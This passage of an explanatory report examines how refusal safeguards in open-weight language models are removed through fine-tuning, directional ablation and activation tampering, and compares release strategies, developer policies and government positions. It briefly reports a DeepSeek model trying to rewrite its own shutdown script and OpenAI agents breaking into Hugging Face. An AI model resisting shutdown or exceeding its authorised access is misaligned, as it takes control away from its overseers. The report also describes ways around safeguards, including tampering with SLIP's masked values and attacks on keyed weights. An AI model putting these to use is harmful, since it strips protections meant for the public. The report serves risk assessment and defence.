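Fine-tuning is another way around the withheld part. Customers can't change the withheld layers, so those layers are effectively frozen, and Wei and colleagues found that freezing even most of a model's weights did little to preserve refusal. SOLID freezes only two of 80 layers in Llama2-70B. Customers fine-tuned the others with low-rank adapters and scored within about two percentage points of a fully open model in mathematics, code, medicine, law and finance.

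Huang and colleagues count this flexibility as a success, which it is for an honest hospital, but harmful fine-tuning uses the same process. Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all refusal from the same 70-billion-weight chat model with an adapter, and an adapter on 78 of its 80 layers would probably work about as well. This is an inference, because the only safety test of SOLID used adversarial prompts rather than fine-tuning. Those prompts succeeded 26.5% of the time against the 7-billion-weight version, compared with 24.9% against a design that hides most of the layers. Hiding the bottom layers also doesn't obstruct training. The calculation that adjusts the weights runs backward from the model's output, so it can adjust every exposed layer without entering the hidden ones. If the top layers were hidden instead, the calculation would have to pass through them, and the operator could refuse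 to allow that.

A developer might also try to hide the activations. SLIP does this, but to protect its weights. If the server and the user exchanged plain activations, the user could work out the withheld part of a matrix from enough pairs of inputs and outputs, just as with the last layer. The server therefore adds a random number to each activation before sending it and removes the effect afterward. Suppose the activation is 5, the random number is 7 and the user's weight is 3. The user receives 12 and returns 36. The server calculated 3 × 7 = 21 in advance, so it subtracts 21 and gets 15, which is 3 × 5. In the actual protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, which makes the number the user receives independent of the real activation.

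The proof of security assumes a user who is curious but follows the protocol, which someone removing refusal would not do. If the user in this example returned 34 instead of 36, the server would end up with 13 instead of 15, so the user can shift a value without being able to read it. Arditi and colleagues showed that a fixed shift at one layer can suppress refusal, with some loss of quality. SLIP also splits only some of the layers. The others run entirely on the user's machine with unmasked activations, which the user can read and overwrite. The masking therefore probably does little to protect refusal, though none of this is a flaw in SLIP as protection against theft.

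A server could check the values it gets back, or run part of the calculation itself and compare the results. It could also look for harmful requests in the activations it receives and stop serving the customer. Sealed hardware on the user's machine could run similar checks, but the developer might not learn what they found. Withholding also limits how far an altered model can spread. A customer who has removed refusal can pass on the edited layers, but they work only for people with access to the withheld part.

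### Weights that need a key

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, instead publish all the weights and withhold only a key. Their Tiered Language Models behave like ordinary models as released. The key is a list of swaps between layers, each exchanging attention heads or single neurons. Applying it moves about 5% of the weights without changing their values, and the rearranged model has abilities that the public one lacks.

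Earlier systems locked an ability behind a password in the prompt. This protection is weak because the same arrangement of weights can still produce the locked ability, and other researchers recovered it by fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. In a tiered model, the public arrangement never learns to use the ability.

A developer can't add this to a finished model, because swapping its weights would destroy it. El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights from scratch in both arrangements at once. Pretraining adjusts the movable 5% of the weights only through the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement learns to rely mostly on the other 95%. The developer then fine-tunes the movable weights on private data through the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for changing the public model's behaviour. Pretraining takes as little as 5% more computation, and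 the smaller public model needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one.

The tests used three harmless stand-ins for sensitive abilities. The keyed version of the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version did not improve at it. On an instruction-following test, the keyed version's win rate rose from about 50% to above 85%, while the public version's was about 15%. In the smaller model, the keyed version memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly and the public version recalled none.

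The security tests also used the biographies. In one, an attacker fine-tuned the public model on half of them, but after 100 passes the model still recalled none of the other half, no better than a model that had never seen any of the biographies. In another, the attacker had a random subset of the swaps that make up the key. Accuracy stayed near zero with up to 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply.

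These tests are fairly narrow. Invented biographies are unrelated to one another, so learning half of them gives few clues to the rest. Real expertise is more connected, and much of it is available elsewhere. For example, anyone could teach the public model Spanish from ordinary Spanish text without breaking the lock. The partial-key test also applied only the known swaps. An attacker with 90% of the key might be able to search for the remaining swaps, or find them through further training.

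El Feghali and colleagues did not test structured searches for the key, analysis of activations, or attacks that combine several kinds of evidence, and they offer no cryptographic proof. The private fine-tuning also leaves traces, and a simple detector based on the size of the weights could partly identify the movable ones, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 54%. Its output does not show how to rearrange them, but it could narrow a search. All the results come from models hundreds of times smaller than the leading open-weight models.

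The key in these experiments restricted access to added abilities and was not used to protect refusal. Users could remove any safety fine-tuning from the public version of a tiered model in the same ways as from any open-weight model. They might gain less by doing so if the most hazardous knowledge were available only with the key. In that respect, the method is closer to filtering the training data than to protecting refusal.

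Locked knowledge is still in every downloaded copy of the model, whereas filtered knowledge is absent from the weights. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key for a 100-billion-weight model would take up about 266 kilobytes, so it would be easy to send to authorised users, and any of them could easily leak it. The developer could not then change the lock on copies that people had already downloaded.

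## What the threat models imply for releasing weights

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can see, change and spend, and what they want to achieve. A developer largely decides what attackers can see and change when it chooses how to release a model. The table compares six forms of release, including the partly locked and keyed designs.

| Form of release | Access it gives | How well refusal survives | Developer's control afterward |
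|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Users send text and read replies | Fairly well, though some prompts get past it | Can monitor, patch and withdraw |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers change the weights by submitting data | Badly, once a harmful job passes screening | Can monitor, patch and withdraw |
| Supervised research access to activations | Researchers read activations, and sometimes change them, on the host's machines | Unchanged if they can only read; very badly if they can write freely | Can monitor, patch and withdraw, if the developer is the host |
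| Partly locked model | Users hold and edit most of the weights | Probably badly, but nobody has tested it directly | Can monitor traffic and cut users off if the locked part is on a server; much less if it is in sealed hardware |
| Keyed weights | Users hold all the weights, but some abilities need a key | Badly in the public version, because the key protects added abilities | Can stop issuing keys, but can't recall the weights or a leaked key |
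| Full weights | Users hold, edit, copy and run everything | Badly; no defence has held against every attack | None over existing copies |

A determined user can produce much the same altered model with hosted fine-tuning as with a full download, but only a host can withdraw it afterward. A form of release can therefore be fairly safe even if it lets users remove refusal. For example, researchers who can edit a hosted model's activations may be able to remove as much refusal as someone with a download, but the host knows who they are, can log their experiments and keeps the weights.

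### Judging a model as if it had no refusals

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated misuse risk by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests the released version, which a determined attacker can alter. The alternative is to judge the model as if it would answer anything. In terms of the safety gap, the developer should measure dangerous capability after the safety training is removed, however low it was before.

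The argument depends on three claims. Removing refusal is cheap, costing under $2.50 for a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. The developer cannot undo a release, because it cannot delete other people's copies. And if enough people have the weights, somebody will remove the refusals. Suppose a million people download a model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of removing its refusals and sharing the result. The chance that nobody does is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 0.005%. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, concludes that guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models.

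The assumption is slightly too pessimistic if taken literally, because edited models often still refuse some requests. But in the 320-billion-weight model that Shi and colleagues edited, few of the remaining refusals were for the most dangerous requests, so they are a poor reason to relax the assumption.

A common objection is that only marginal risk matters, meaning the risk with the release minus the risk without it. If people can already download an equally capable model and remove its refusals, another one adds little risk. By this standard, the developer has to measure how much risk the release adds. A fair comparison would remove refusals from both models, so the objection doesn't make refusal a better safeguard. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

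If developers judge each release only by its marginal risk, small increases can add up. Suppose each developer releases a model only if it scores no more than 2 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability. After ten releases, the best score could be 20 points higher, even though every release met the limit. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to consider absolute risk as well.

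Another objection is that people can manipulate closed models too. In a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, despite the guardrails. But open-weight models generally seem easier to manipulate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the security startup Gray Swan in which attackers hid instructions in material a model was processing. Within 15 attacks, they compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open Nemotron model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. These tests measure whether a model follows planted instructions, which is only loosely related to whether it refuses harmful requests.

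The developer of a closed model can also respond to misuse that the model fails to prevent. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its model Claude, including in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. This advantage is limited to misuse that the developer notices.

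Open weights also have benefits that a misuse test doesn't count. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a nearly leading model. Most of the experiments on refusal directions would also have been impossible without downloadable models. Organisations that run a model themselves can keep sensitive data on their own machines. And any company can host a public model, so competition pushes prices toward the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues. The savings can be large. The digital bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

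A model's refusals sometimes hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, a commercial model's guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigators, who turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* describes the incident and a disagreement about how far it generalises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defences would take years.

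These benefits are reasons to accept some risk, but they don't make refusals harder to remove, so the developer still has to estimate the risk separately.

Most people who would misuse a model probably lack technical skill, but one skilled person can publish an altered copy for everyone else, as people have done with Qwen3.8 27B and Olmo 3.1. Lack of skill is a bigger obstacle when using the copy, because a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or be able to do the laboratory work. The largest models also need expensive hardware. How much a model helps a novice overcome these obstacles depends on its abilities.

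### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to judge a model this way before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which is a question about absolute risk. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, which is a question about marginal risk.

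Wallace and colleagues assumed a well-funded attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, which are probably better than most attackers have. They made one version that did not refuse requests and trained others for biology or hacking. They then compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model by manipulating it or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts.

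On OpenAI's four biology tests, the most capable version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor browsing, another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

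The hacking results were different because gpt-oss had never refused those tests, so removing refusal could not help. Further training raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In more realistic simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

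The study gave the open-weight competitors no comparable training, so it understates what people could already do with them and overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss. But the researchers also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. A better attack might have produced a more dangerous model, so the result on absolute risk is less certain.

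METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented, including one to report how much of the model's failure came from refusal and how much from lack of ability. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them.

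That omission matters because o3, the main comparison, was close to the High threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find errors in laboratory protocols. An outsider therefore can't tell how much better gpt-oss would have had to do to reach High. METR also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a legitimate biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. It took no position on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

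OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the original model, but that OpenAI also considers threat models and available safeguards. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, so the 2025 result is little help in judging the much stronger models of late 2026.

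### What other developers have done since

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025. For six of them, developers reported curating training data for safety. No developer reported tamper-resistant training or staged release, and tests of deliberate tampering were published only for gpt-oss. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders could not check this.

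At least one other developer has since reported such a study. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, July 2026) describes how the company assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, or its ability to handle images and audio, would make harmful abilities easier to use, which test scores alone might miss.

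DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has made open weights central to its business, published a release policy on December 3, 2026. The company says open weights will remain central. But approval to offer a model online no longer implies approval to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each area, DeepSeek places a planned release in one of three tiers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the tiers as follows.

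| Tier | Compared with other models | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading models overall | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the leading models | Not allowed unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin |

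The tiers are based on how much risk a model adds to what is already available, so their boundaries move whenever another developer releases a stronger model. A model in L3 today could fall into L2 next year without becoming any safer. The red lines are meant to be a more absolute limit, but DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgment, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

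DeepSeek's policy treats a model's safety training and the external guardrails around its service as separate protections. If DeepSeek's tests switch off only the guardrails, the model could still refuse requests, and DeepSeek would learn little about what an attacker could do by editing the weights.

Even the simpler test can be informative. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI, in an outside evaluation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Someone who downloads the model doesn't get those guardrails.

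Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese developers have instead released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities, according to the Bulgarian article. It also cites an October 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. A worst-case fine-tuning study is more demanding than most such tests.

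### Releasing in stages

Casper and colleagues argue for widening access gradually before a full release. A developer could begin with a small group of testers, then offer a hosted service, fine-tuning, or a model with some layers withheld. At each stage, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, study possible harms and change its plans while it still controls the weights.

A trial of hosted fine-tuning is useful here because it lets a developer see what people want to change about a model. Casper and colleagues say that the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data during such a trial, since the aim is to observe realistic misuse. A permanent fine-tuning service, by contrast, should restrict it. Leaving the data unrestricted means accepting some harmful use in exchange for information, though the developer can still shut the trial down.

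Another reason for releasing a model in stages, according to Thinking Machines, is to give defenders time. Security teams that get access before the public can use the model to find and fix flaws. The company says the stages must also move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

A trial with no misuse is limited evidence that full release would be safe. If 3,000 people use a model and none of them misuses it, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misuse is about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. If three million people later download the weights, a misuse rate of 0.1% would mean 3,000 misusers. The limit applies to these later users only if they resemble the trial users, which is unlikely if the developer vetted the trial users, and someone planning serious harm can wait to download the weights.

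A trial also reveals only what users can do with the access they have. Customers who can only send prompts can't try directional ablation, and customers of a fine-tuning service can't edit the weights directly. The developer has to test those attacks itself or give outside researchers enough access to try them. Staged release can therefore reveal unexpected uses of a model, but tampering tests are better evidence of what it could do after someone modifies it.

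### Official positions

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the marginal risks, meaning those that open weights add, and be ready to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar trade-off but does not recommend particular policies. It says that open-weight models help researchers and people with fewer resources, but that their safeguards are easier to remove and the models cannot be recalled.

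US policy has since moved toward testing the most capable models, whether open or closed. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and to develop classified tests of advanced hacking ability. A model whose abilities pass a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", regardless of how often it refuses requests. Homeland Security News Wire notes that there seem to be no plans for systematic tests of how models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

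In July 2026 a separate dispute began over Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that rivals leading US models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of US models without permission, and that the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory safety testing. More than 70 companies signed a letter opposing a ban on open weights.

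Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He favours mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models. According to Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'*, he also argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers are rarely legitimate US companies. That seems right, since an attacker can still download the weights.

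The EU's binding AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds that safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Ordinary refusal training would have trouble meeting that standard in an open-weight model.

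The UK government's AI Security Institute has concentrated on measuring the risk. In July 2026 it estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). That lag is shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite for capabilities in general. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. If the institute's estimate applied to that model, downloadable models would have matched it by about November. This would leave defenders little time to fix flaws before attackers could use similar models without supervision.

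China's rules have mainly covered public online services inside the country, so they have had less effect on weights that companies published abroad. In September 2026 a national standards committee, TC260, issued the third version of its AI safety framework. The Bulgarian article says this version was the first to warn that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. The article also presents DeepSeek's new policy as a direct result of this change in attitude.

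### Which decisions depend on refusal

Whether to publish a model's weights should depend mainly on the model's dangerous abilities. A high refusal rate is not a good reason to release a model that could seriously help an attacker once it stopped refusing. Measures that reduce the abilities themselves, such as filtering the training data or weakening the model's hacking skills, should count for more, though the developer should check how easily further training restores those abilities.

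A developer deciding whether to release weights could count refusal training as a partial safeguard if it survives realistic tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls for pre-release tests that manipulate prompts, activations and weights. Homeland Security News Wire also recommends testing resistance to abliteration. Passing only one kind of test would be weak evidence of robustness, since defences against fine-tuning have often failed against ablation.

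Refusal matters much more for a hosted model, where it works alongside monitoring, filters and account bans. Evidence about refusal should therefore influence whether a developer offers fine-tuning, how carefully it screens the training data, and whether it lets researchers change activations or only read them.

It also matters to companies that build services on open-weight models. They usually want the model to refuse harmful requests, and their customers can't edit it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA that such companies may have to supply the safeguards a hosted provider would otherwise run. They should also use cryptographic signatures to check that a downloaded file matches the original, because someone may have altered the copy. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can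 weaken its protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks.

The hardest release decisions concern models whose abilities are close to a dangerous threshold. Test results are noisy, developers set many of the thresholds themselves, and withholding a few layers has not been shown to protect a model's refusal of harmful requests. Publication cannot be reversed. Keeping such a model on the developer's own servers has drawbacks for researchers, customers and competition, but the developer can still publish the weights later if defences improve or the tests turn out to have been too pessimistic.
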